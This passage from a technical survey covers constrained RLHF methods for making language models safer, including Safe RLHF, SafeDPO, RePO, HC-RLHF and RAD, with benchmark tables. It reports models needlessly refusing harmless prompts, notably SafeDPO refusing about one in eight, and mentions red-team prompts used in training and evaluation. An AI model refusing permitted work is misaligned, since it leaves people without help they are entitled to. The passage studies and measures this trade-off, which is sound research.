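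Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model as well as the penalty. Safe RLHF's cost model learns partly from comparisons between responses, whereas theirs learns only from labels of safe or unsafe. Trained on Safe RLHF's data and tested on 1,000 held-out examples, their model wrongly flagged 22 of 466 safe responses and missed 8 of 534 unsafe ones. The Safe RLHF model wrongly flagged 422 safe responses and missed no unsafe ones.

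They tested the two changes separately on JailbreakBench, 200 prompts meant to draw harmful answers from a model. Human evaluators and WildGuard, an independent safety classifier, judged the responses.

| Cost model | Constraint method | Safe (human) | Safe and helpful (human) | Safe (WildGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Learned multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
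| New | Learned multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| New | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

In the human ratings, using the fixed penalty instead of a learned multiplier improved safety by 10.5 percentage points with the old cost model and 20.5 with the new one. Switching to the new cost model helped somewhat more, adding 14 points with a learned multiplier and 24 with the fixed penalty.

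Pandit and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they state that evaluators preferred their model in about 60 percent of comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Against Safe RLHF, with ties counted as half a win, the rates were 54.4 percent for helpfulness and 59.5 percent for harmlessness. Against two other safety methods, the harmlessness rates were only 51.9 and 51.3 percent.

The fixed penalty also needs tuning. With $\lambda$ at 30, every response in one test fell within the safe range, but many became less helpful. Pandit and colleagues tried several values and settled on 20. They compared the setting of 30 with a multiplier that varied between 3 and 10, and the varying multiplier left many harmful responses. The fixed penalty was at least three times as strong, so this comparison does not show that holding it constant made the responses safer.

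### Multipliers in GRPO

With GRPO, a multiplier can have the wrong effect even if it has settled. The usual procedure combines the rewards and costs into one number and then standardizes it within the group. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the last step changes the weights. Component $j$, with multiplier $\lambda_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ within the group, ends up with an effective weight of

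$$\lambda_j\, \frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_S}$$

where $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the combined score. Since $\sigma_S$ depends on every multiplier, changing one of them changes the effective weights of all the components.

In some groups the multiplier has no effect. Suppose four responses earn the same reward and one violates a constraint. The combined scores differ only by the penalty $\lambda$, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The violating response has an advantage of −1.73 and the others 0.58, whether $\lambda$ is 0.01 or 0.9.

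Constrained GRPO calculates a separate advantage for the reward and for each cost, then combines the advantages using the multipliers. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the violating response's advantage is now −0.017. Moskovitz and colleagues' version of PPO also combined advantages but did not standardize each one within a group.

Separate standardization introduces its own distortion. If one response in 16 violates a constraint, the standard deviation of that cost is 0.24, so dividing by it makes the penalty about four times as large. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not exactly preserve the original constrained objective. The method also gives no signal about a constraint when every response in a group violates it.

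They first compared the two approaches in a 10-by-10 grid, where an agent had to reach a goal while keeping its rates of stepping on lava and running low on battery at or below 1 percent. Combining rewards drove both violation rates close to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small. This fits the four-response example, since the reward for reaching the goal is often the same across a group. Combining advantages let the violation rates rise toward the permitted 1 percent and gave more consistent results across five runs.

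The other tests used larger models. In the driving test, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model planned routes, with targets of 99 percent for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction. In the school mathematics test, the objective was to keep answers short while meeting minimum rates for correctness and valid formatting. The table gives an overall driving score from 0 to 1 and the share of correct mathematics answers.

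| Test | PPO with multipliers | GRPO, combined rewards | GRPO, combined advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, real scenes | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.774 |
| Driving, synthetic scenes | 0.536 | 0.436 | 0.516 |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion parameters | 60.4% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| Mathematics, 3 billion parameters | 64.2% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 89.1% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

Combining advantages beat combining rewards in every row. PPO remained slightly ahead on synthetic driving scenes and with the largest mathematics model.

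The distortion is visible in the driving test's training records. With combined rewards, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but the policy kept improving its progress along the route and never reached the 99 percent target. With combined advantages, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. Around step 2,500, collision avoidance worsened and its multiplier rose sharply, still reacting only after a violation.

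The constraints did not hold fully on new examples. On real driving scenes, the version with combined advantages stayed on the drivable area 92.8 percent of the time. In mathematics, the three model sizes had to answer 75, 90 and 95 percent of questions correctly. All three met their targets in training but fell short on the test questions. Girgis and colleagues set lower targets for the smaller models because an unreachable target can stall progress on the other constraints. The multipliers in their method share a fixed total, so one that keeps rising takes weight from the others.

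## How does Safe RLHF trade helpfulness against harm?

To limit harm, a developer can derive a threshold from people's labels of responses as safe or unsafe instead of from training experiments. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used such labels to train a *cost model*, a reward model for harm in which higher scores are worse and zero is the boundary between safe and unsafe. They then trained Alpaca-7B to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit.

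### Separate rankings and a safety label

Annotators worked in two stages, following a procedure that *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu et al., 2023) describes for a public dataset from the same group at Peking University. An annotator first checked a prompt and its response against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. The pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Because the label covers the prompt and response together, a good answer to a dangerous question can be labeled safe.

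The annotator then ranked several responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two rankings can be opposites. A response with detailed instructions for making methamphetamine ranks high on helpfulness and very low on harmlessness. With a single ranking, each annotator would have to decide how much harm to accept for a more useful answer, and annotators would decide differently.

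Dai and colleagues compared judging helpfulness and safety separately with giving a single overall ranking, using responses from their first round of training. Annotators agreed with one another 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, but 61.7 percent on the overall ranking. In quality checks, the researchers approved at least 90 percent of the separate judgments and less than 80 percent of the overall ones.

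Annotators agreed less often in the larger BeaverTails dataset, which has about 334,000 safety labels and 362,000 comparisons for each quality. They agreed on 62.4 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 60.9 percent of harmlessness comparisons, close to the rate for the single ranking in *Safe RLHF*, although the two studies used different sets of responses. They agreed 81.7 percent of the time on whether a response was safe, so the safety label, which determines the threshold, is more reliable than the comparisons.

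### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The reward model for helpfulness learned from rankings with the usual pairwise loss. The cost model learned from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. If $y_1$ is the more harmful of two responses, its loss for the pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_1) - C(x,y_2)\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(s_1 C(x,y_1)\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(s_2 C(x,y_2)\big)$$

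where $C$ is the cost and each $s$ is +1 for a response labeled unsafe and −1 for one labeled safe. The first term concerns only which response is worse. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

Dai and colleagues justify these two terms by imagining a response $y_0$ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Unsafe responses are all more harmful than $y_0$ and safe responses are all less harmful, so a safety label is a comparison with $y_0$. Under the pairwise formula, an unsafe response $y$ is judged more harmful than $y_0$ with probability $\sigma(C(x,y) - 0)$, which is the quantity inside the logarithm. The formula uses only the cost of $y_0$, so the response itself never has to be written.

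The safety labels keep the cost model from adding a constant to all its scores for a prompt, as an ordinary reward model can, so a cost of zero can mean the same thing on every prompt. Suppose an unsafe response has a cost of 2 and a safe one a cost of −2. The comparison term of the loss is 0.02, and the two label terms add up to 0.25. If the model adds 3 to both costs, the comparison term stays the same, but the label terms rise to 1.32 because the safe response now has a cost of 1.

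Safe RLHF's cost model supplies a threshold before the policy is trained, whereas finding a proxy point requires training runs. But the threshold, zero cost, reflects only where annotators thought a response became harmful. It doesn't show where the score stops tracking true quality, so it can't reveal whether the policy has learned to produce harmful responses that the cost model scores as safe.

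The position of zero is also only as accurate as the cost model. The model put 95.6 percent of test responses on the correct side of zero in the first round, but only about 85 percent in the next two. In Pandit and colleagues' test, a Safe RLHF cost model wrongly flagged most of the safe responses as unsafe. Such errors make a limit of zero stricter than the annotators intended.

### The constraint and its multiplier

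Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* explains that this condition is hard to impose on a neural network because it covers every response the network could possibly produce. Dai and colleagues limited the average instead, even though some responses can then still be harmful:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

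Here $R$ is the helpfulness reward. A larger offset $d$ makes the limit stricter, because the average cost must be at most $-d$. Dai and colleagues set $d$ to 0 in the first round and 3 in the next two. The labels define what a cost of zero means for a single response, but a developer still has to decide how far below zero the average should be.

Safe RLHF trains the policy to maximize $R - \lambda C$, where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much helpfulness the policy should give up to avoid one unit of cost. Suppose a refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −4, while a full answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the refusal scores 1 and the answer 2, so training favors the answer. At $\lambda = 1$, the refusal scores 3 and the answer 1. Training favors the refusal once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.67.

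Safe RLHF estimates separate advantages for reward and cost, combines them, and divides the result by $1 + \lambda$ so that a large multiplier doesn't produce large updates. It splits the KL penalty equally between the reward and the cost, so that after the division the penalty's strength doesn't depend on $\lambda$.

The multiplier changes according to

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\, J_C$$

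where $\alpha$ is a step size and $J_C$ is a moving average of the cost plus $d$. Working with the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 and an average cost 5 units over the limit, a multiplier of 1 rises to about 1.05. A multiplier of 0.1 rises by only 0.0005, a hundred times less, so one that has fallen very low responds slowly to a new violation.

In the first round, $\lambda$ started at 1 and fell once the policy met the limit, which shifted the emphasis from reducing harm to being helpful. By the third round, the policy was already safe enough that training mostly preserved its harmlessness while raising its reward.

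### Three rounds of training

Each round began with the model from the previous one. Dai and colleagues generated three to six responses per prompt, had annotators judge them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also *red-teamed* the model, attacking it with prompts designed to draw out harmful responses, and added the successful attacks to the training prompts. One attack asked for the advantages of restricting access to education. Beaver-v2, the model from the second round, gave a list, while Beaver-v3 refused.

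| | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 | Beaver-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New red-team prompts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting multiplier | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier step size | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cost model's accuracy on safety labels | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

Dai and colleagues had human evaluators compare the models' responses in pairs, then converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. From Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3, the score rose by 363.86 for helpfulness and 237.98 for harmlessness. On the standard Elo scale, this means Beaver-v3 would win about 89 percent of comparisons with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 80 percent on harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 244.91 for helpfulness and 268.31 for harmlessness. Annotators labeled 53.08 percent of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of Beaver-v3's.

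The evaluation prompts covered the 14 harm categories and included a tenth of the prompts from each round of red teaming. The 2.45 percent rate therefore applies to prompts that often invite harm. Some of these prompts came from the same red-teaming sessions as the training prompts, so a new kind of attack could succeed more often.

### Which parts of the method mattered

The three rounds cannot show how much of the improvement came from the constraint. Between rounds, Dai and colleagues changed the prompts, responses, reward and cost models, and starting policy. They also lowered the cost limit after the first round. They did not run three rounds without red teaming, or three rounds of ordinary RLHF on the same prompts.

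Comparisons within a single round are more informative. Ji and colleagues trained several versions of Alpaca-7B on the smaller release of BeaverTails, without the later red teaming, and used GPT-4 to compare each version with the original.

| Training | More helpful | More harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Constrained PPO, highest of 14 harm probabilities as the cost | 74.0% | 64.5% |
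| Constrained PPO, average of 14 harm probabilities as the cost | 69.4% | 59.1% |
| PPO on a single overall ranking | 65.1% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF did much better than PPO on a single ranking, so a large improvement is possible without red teaming. But this comparison changes both the annotation and the training method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. Dai and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that training on a single ranking clearly improved helpfulness but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. They also report that the learned multiplier did better than seven fixed cost weights in a separate test.

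The two middle rows replace the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm. Ji and colleagues concluded that rankings add useful information by showing which of two unsafe responses is worse. They suggested that averaging the classifiers did especially badly because a response that falls into several categories isn't necessarily more harmful than a response in one. Dai and colleagues also found that using a safety classifier's score as the cost reduced harm much less than using the cost model.

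Later evidence makes the value of rankings less certain. Pandit and colleagues trained a cost model only on safety labels, and it led to safer responses than the Safe RLHF cost model did. A single cost model can therefore work well without rankings, and the poor results in the table may be partly due to how Ji and colleagues combined the 14 classifiers.

Some of Safe RLHF's safety gain may come from training for helpfulness. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reran Safe RLHF and also ran PPO on the helpfulness reward alone, with no cost model. PPO produced the more harmless response in 60.7 percent of comparisons with the starting model. Safe RLHF reached 76.5 percent, so the cost model and constraint together added about 16 points.

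Safe RLHF also ended with a higher helpfulness reward than PPO on reward alone, 4.05 against 2.78. A constraint cannot raise the highest reward available at a given distance from the reference policy, so PPO on reward alone must have either stopped short of its best result or stayed closer to the reference policy. Either could also have affected its harmlessness, which weakens the comparison.

### The price in helpfulness

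The large gain in Beaver-v3's helpfulness score depends on what evaluators counted as helpful. In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) object that Dai and colleagues used red-team prompts to judge helpfulness as well as safety. When a prompt asks for something harmful, evaluators may consider a polite refusal the more helpful response. In early experiments, GPT-4 rated Beaver-v2 as more helpful than Wachi and colleagues thought it was. They therefore measured helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and safety on 83 red-team prompts.

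Another human evaluation supports this objection. In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had five annotators judge responses to 100 prompts from the Safe RLHF data. On a scale from 0 to 1, Safe RLHF raised the fine-tuned starting model's safety score from 0.43 to 0.93 but lowered its helpfulness score from 0.87 to 0.50, whereas the Elo scores had shown gains in both. Kim and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to their evaluation defining helpfulness differently from the Safe RLHF dataset.

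Automatic judges have difficulty separating helpfulness from harmlessness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings across a range of models and settings. GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness scores correlated at 0.73, while scores from the published Safe RLHF reward and cost models correlated at 0.13. A judge that rates safer answers as more helpful will tend to hide the trade-off.

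Withholding harmful details is often the intended behavior on a red-team prompt, so these results don't mean that Safe RLHF made the model unhelpful in general. But the Elo gain of 363.86 is not good evidence that Beaver-v3 gives better answers to everyday questions.

### Solving the same problem without PPO

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and a policy, which takes a lot of memory and computation. Several later methods use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of responses without reinforcement learning.

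DPO starts from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$. Solving that formula for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when the pairwise loss compares two responses, leaving

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big)$$

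where $y_w$ is the preferred response. Minimizing this loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other, compared with the reference policy.

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) introduces Constrained DPO, which keeps the reward and cost models but replaces PPO with DPO. For a given multiplier $\lambda$, the method scores each response by $r - \lambda c$, relabels the pairs by those scores and trains on them. It then measures the average cost, adjusts $\lambda$ and repeats.

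With a cost limit of zero and $\lambda = 0.4$, Llama-2-7B trained with constrained DPO had an average reward of 4.26 and an average cost of −0.58. Beaver-v1 had a much lower reward, 0.39, but its cost of −11.64 was also far below the limit. At $\lambda = 1$, constrained DPO had a cost of −9.47, closer to Beaver-v1's, and its reward of 2.90 was still higher. The starting model may explain part of the difference, because Beaver-v1 was trained from Alpaca-7B.

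Wachi and colleagues split the problem into two steps. Their method, SACPO, first trains the policy for helpfulness and then trains the result for safety. If $g$ is a safety score, the ideal policy for both goals is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp\Big(\frac{r + \lambda g}{\beta}\Big) = \Big[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp\Big(\frac{r}{\beta}\Big)\Big]\exp\Big(\frac{\lambda g}{\beta}\Big)$$

The part in brackets is the ideal policy for helpfulness alone, up to a constant for each prompt. Safety training can therefore use that policy as its reference, with $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. In theory it doesn't matter whether helpfulness or safety training comes first, but in practice the two orders sometimes gave noticeably different results.

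GPT-4 judged SACPO with DPO in both steps to be more helpful and more harmless than Safe RLHF. But SACPO does not learn $\lambda$ during training, so Wachi and colleagues instead tried a range of values for $\beta/\lambda$. In a variant that takes less compute, they averaged the parameters of the helpful model and a very cautious one in different proportions, which gives a choice of trade-offs without further training.

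SafeDPO, the method that Kim and colleagues introduced, returns to the requirement that every response be safe. In theory, it treats an unsafe response as having a reward of minus infinity, so the ideal policy never produces it. In practice, it edits the preference data before running DPO:

- If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two switch places.
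- If both are unsafe, the pair is left out.

The method needs no reward model, cost model or multiplier. An optional margin widens the gap between safe and unsafe responses. Kim and colleagues prove that this margin leaves the ideal policy unchanged, while *BSO* (2026) describes the margin as a heuristic that does not follow from the original objective.

Kim and colleagues tested these methods on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble unsafe requests, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 judged the responses.

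| Method | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO without pairs whose preferred response is unsafe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SACPO | 86.0% | 2.4% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

Removing pairs in which annotators preferred an unsafe response helped only a little. Reversing the preference in those pairs helped much more, because training then lowered the probability of the unsafe response. SafeDPO eliminated harmful responses in this test but refused about one harmless prompt in eight, nearly four times as many as Safe RLHF. SACPO and Safe RLHF differed by only three responses to unsafe prompts and two refusals of harmless ones.

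SafeDPO's guarantee also assumes correct safety labels. Annotators in the BeaverTails project disagreed on about 18 percent of these labels, and each mistaken label can reverse a preference pair or remove it. A cost model can average out some of this noise by learning from many similar responses before policy training begins.

### Setting the multiplier after training

Chittepu and colleagues apply the same constraint without changing the model's parameters. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), which they introduced in July 2026, calculates $\lambda$ from sample responses and then uses $r - \lambda c$ to choose among new ones. With a limit of $\tau$ on average cost, the best multiplier minimizes

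$$g(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}} \exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\Big] + \lambda\tau$$

The slope of $g$ at any $\lambda$ equals $\tau$ minus the average cost of the ideal policy for that $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ never raises this average cost, so a binary search can find the $\lambda$ at which the average cost equals the limit $\tau$. The search used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each.

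For Llama-3.2-3B, stricter safety limits required a larger penalty on harm. Choosing the most helpful of 20 responses already gave an average cost of −3.5, so a limit of −3 needed no penalty ($\lambda = 0$). A limit of −4 required a multiplier of 0.6, and −4.5 required 17.4. No multiplier could bring the average cost down to −5, because selection is limited to responses the model already produces.

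The formula describes a policy that samples responses in proportion to their exponential weights, whereas best-of-n always picks the highest-scoring response. Even so, for limits between −3.5 and −4.5, the average cost stayed below the limit and within 0.15 of it.

Chittepu and colleagues used a cost limit of −4 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B because the two models started with different average costs. They describe training the cost model with the standard pairwise objective, which by itself does not tie a cost of zero to a safety label. A limit of 0.8 therefore does not correspond to a fixed level of harm, and the two limits may not represent the same standard of safety.

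On Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness with either the Safe RLHF reward and cost models or GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Among methods that leave the model unchanged, best-of-n with LARA gave the best balance under the reward and cost models. Safe RLHF therefore remained competitive on a newer model in 2026, although its training took four data-center GPUs and LARA needs no training of the policy.

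There is less evidence on larger models. SafeDPO produced between 95.5 and 97.9 percent safe responses on models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, with no consistent trend by size. Its helpfulness score was between 4.3 and 4.9 for models up to 8 billion parameters and 7.6 for the 13-billion-parameter model. Chittepu and colleagues found that LARA met its cost limit on Llama-3.1-8B. Neither result shows how Safe RLHF itself would perform on a larger model, where learning the multiplier during PPO might be easier or harder to control.

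## Does a limit on average harm protect each prompt?

Safe RLHF limits the average harm of a policy's responses over all prompts. A policy can meet this limit while answering some prompts harmfully, because very safe answers to other prompts bring the average down. Several later methods set stricter conditions, though *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the average limit as the standard one.

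### How safe answers offset a harmful one

A limit on average harm does not protect each prompt, because safe answers can offset a harmful one. Suppose a policy answers ten prompts, and any answer with a harm score above zero is unsafe. Nine answers score −1 and one scores +8. The average is −0.1, so the policy meets a limit of zero. If every negative score counts as zero instead, the average is 0.8. This average, the mean of the positive parts, is zero only when no answer is harmful.

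A lower limit does not solve the problem. If the nine safe answers each had a cost of −5, the average would be −3.7. That would meet even the limit of −3 from Safe RLHF's later rounds, but the harmful answer would be as harmful as before.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this effect safety compensation. It can also make safe answers worse. Under an average limit, lowering a safe answer's cost from −1 to −2 counts as much as lowering the harmful answer's cost from 8 to 7, and replacing the safe answer with a needless refusal may be the easier way to reduce the average. Peng and colleagues warn that some responses can become too restrictive while others remain unsafe.

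The fixed penalty that Pandit and colleagues use does not protect each prompt either. It applies to the positive part of the average, which is zero in this example, rather than to the average of the positive parts.

### A penalty for each harmful response

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the method that Peng and colleagues propose, requires a cost of zero or less for every response the policy gives to every prompt. This is the same as requiring the mean of the positive parts to be zero, so RePO trains the policy to maximize

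$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C(x,y))\big]$$

where $R$ is the helpfulness reward and $C$ the cost. After each batch, the penalty weight changes according to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\big(\lambda + \alpha\, m,\; \lambda_{\max}\big)$$

where $m$ is the batch's mean positive part and $\alpha$ a step size. In the example, with $\alpha$ at 0.1, $\lambda$ rises by 0.08, whereas Safe RLHF's multiplier would fall because the average is below zero. RePO's $\lambda$ never falls, since $m$ cannot be negative.

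For a safe response, the policy update uses only helpfulness, so extra caution adds no reward. For an unsafe response, it combines the reward and cost advantages as Safe RLHF does. A harmful response can still become more likely if the value function predicted a worse outcome.

The objective matches the strict requirement only if $\lambda$ can grow without limit. Peng and colleagues capped it at 15 for one model and 80 for another to keep training under control. With $\lambda$ at 15, a response with a cost of 0.1 loses 1.5 points, so it still beats a safe response whose reward is 2 points lower. Pandit and colleagues chose an average limit partly because they expected enforcement on every response to be brittle, with the single worst violation driving training. RePO avoids this by averaging the violations, but it does not guarantee that any particular prompt is safe.

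Peng and colleagues tested Alpaca-7B on sets of prompts for which its average cost started above, near or below zero. Even where the average met the limit, nearly half of the responses were unsafe. At the end of training with Safe RLHF, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still unsafe, compared with only a few under RePO.

The table compares finished models. The reward change is relative to the starting model, and the third and fourth columns use the same cost model that guided training. GPT-4o judged safety mostly on different prompts.

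| Model and training | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, starting model | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, starting model | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
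| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF is a clear example of safe responses compensating for unsafe ones. Its average cost was almost 7 points below the limit, yet nearly a quarter of its responses were unsafe. RePO did better on every measure, but the comparison isolates the effect of the new penalty less fully than Peng and colleagues suggest. For Alpaca-7B, they compared RePO with a Safe RLHF model that its developers had already published. For Llama, they trained both versions but used a learning rate two and a half times as high for RePO.

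### A tested limit on the average

Another weakness of an average limit is that developers measure the average on a sample of responses, and the true average may be higher. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* with HC-RLHF, a method that adds a safety margin during training and then tests the finished policy on prompts not used in training.

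During training, the policy must satisfy

$$\bar{C} + K s \le \tau$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the average cost in the sample, $s$ the standard deviation of the costs and $\tau$ the limit. The factor $K$ shrinks as the batch and the test set grow. Training checks many versions of the policy on the same data, and some could pass by luck, so Chittepu and colleagues make $K$ several times larger than a single check would need.

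With batches of 64 responses, 4,000 test prompts and a permitted failure rate of 10 percent, $K$ is about 0.69. A policy whose costs follow the nine-to-one pattern has a standard deviation of 2.7, so its average would have to be about 1.9 below the limit. The margin shrinks as costs move closer together, which rewards the policy for correcting its worst answers but also penalizes unusually safe ones.

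The finished policy then answers $m$ test prompts. HC-RLHF returns it only if

$$\bar{C} + \frac{t\,s}{\sqrt{m}} \le \tau$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the permitted failure rate $\delta$. Otherwise the result is "No Solution Found", and the developer might keep the original model. The guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(\text{true average cost} \le \tau\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

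with "No Solution Found" counted as a success. If $\delta$ is 0.1, at most one run in ten would return a policy whose true average exceeds the limit. The probability concerns repeated runs of the whole procedure on new data. It does not mean that 90 percent of responses are safe.

The test alone would accept the policy in the example. With 4,000 test responses in the same proportions, the upper bound on average cost is about −0.05, so the policy passes a limit of zero despite giving 400 harmful answers. HC-RLHF therefore makes the average limit more reliable, but harmless answers can still offset harmful ones.

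The t-test is exact only when the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples. Chittepu and colleagues also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that costs lie within a known range. For costs between −20 and 20, this version would widen the margin in this example from 0.05 to 0.68.

In 30 training runs with Qwen2-1.5B, each on 1,000 prompts, every policy passed the safety test and met the limit on a large separate dataset. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, 30 successes in a row would happen only about 4 percent of the time. But because every policy met the limit, these runs do not show how well the test catches unsafe ones.

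A second experiment tested five limits on Llama-3.2-3B, with one run of each method per limit. HC-RLHF met all five. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12.

GPT-4o-mini also compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's response more helpful in 55 percent of cases and less helpful in 30 percent. It judged the response more harmless in 46 percent and less harmless in 29 percent. The stricter limit is unlikely to explain the gain in helpfulness. The two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, which may account for some of it.

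### Comparing the whole range of costs

A developer can also compare the trained policy's whole cost distribution with the reference policy's. To do this, the developer sorts each policy's costs from lowest to highest. The trained policy is safer in the sense of *first-order stochastic dominance* if its cost at every rank is no higher than the reference policy's. Equivalently, it exceeds any given level of harm no more often than the reference policy does.

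Suppose the reference policy gives ten answers with a cost of 1 each, and the trained policy gives ten answers with the costs from the earlier example, nine of −1 and one of 8. The average cost falls from 1 to −0.1, but the trained policy fails the dominance test because its worst answer has a cost of 8, while the reference policy's worst has a cost of 1.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, base a method called RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance) on this idea. If $Q(q)$ is the cost at percentile $q$, written as a number from 0 to 1, RAD requires

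$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\; Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

where $w$ sets how much each percentile counts and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the condition.

This condition is weaker than dominance because it adds up the improvements and ignores any percentile that gets worse. In the example, nine answers improve by 2 each, for a total of 1.8 with equal weights, so the policy would meet the condition with $\kappa$ at 1.5. Reducing the worst cost from 8 to 7 would not change the total. With equal weights, the condition is even weaker than a limit on the average, since any policy that lowers the average by $\kappa$ also meets it. Chittepu and colleagues prove that RAD lowers the weighted cost by at least $\kappa$ when no percentile gets worse. They state that any increases in cost at individual percentiles typically approach zero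 as training converges.

The condition is more useful when it weights responses unequally. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 0.9 averages only the worst tenth of responses. The policy in the example would fail a condition based on CVaR, because its only response in that tenth got worse.

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven sets of weights and three random seeds for each. The cost model classified 55 percent of the starting model's responses as safe, compared with 93 percent for Safe RLHF. GPT-4o-mini judged which response was less harmful on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

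| RAD weights | Safe responses | HarmBench, wins and losses against Safe RLHF | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% and 39.8% | Similar |
| Near the 90th percentile (VaR) | 88% | 39.6% and 31.8% | Lower |
| Worst tenth (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% and 24.9% | Lower |
| Rising in proportion to rank | 94% | 34.2% and 28.9% | Lower |
| Rising with the square of rank | 96% | 30.4% and 20.7% | Similar |
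| Rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% and 19.9% | Similar |
| Wang weights, from insurance pricing | 96% | 24.7% and 25.5% | Similar |

Equal weights gave no improvement over Safe RLHF, as expected from such a weak condition. Emphasizing the worst responses usually helped, but many differences on HarmBench were small compared with the variation between seeds. The CVaR version reduced the cost of the worst tenth of responses, although its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, so the weights changed which responses training improved. Like HC-RLHF, RAD used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from Safe RLHF.

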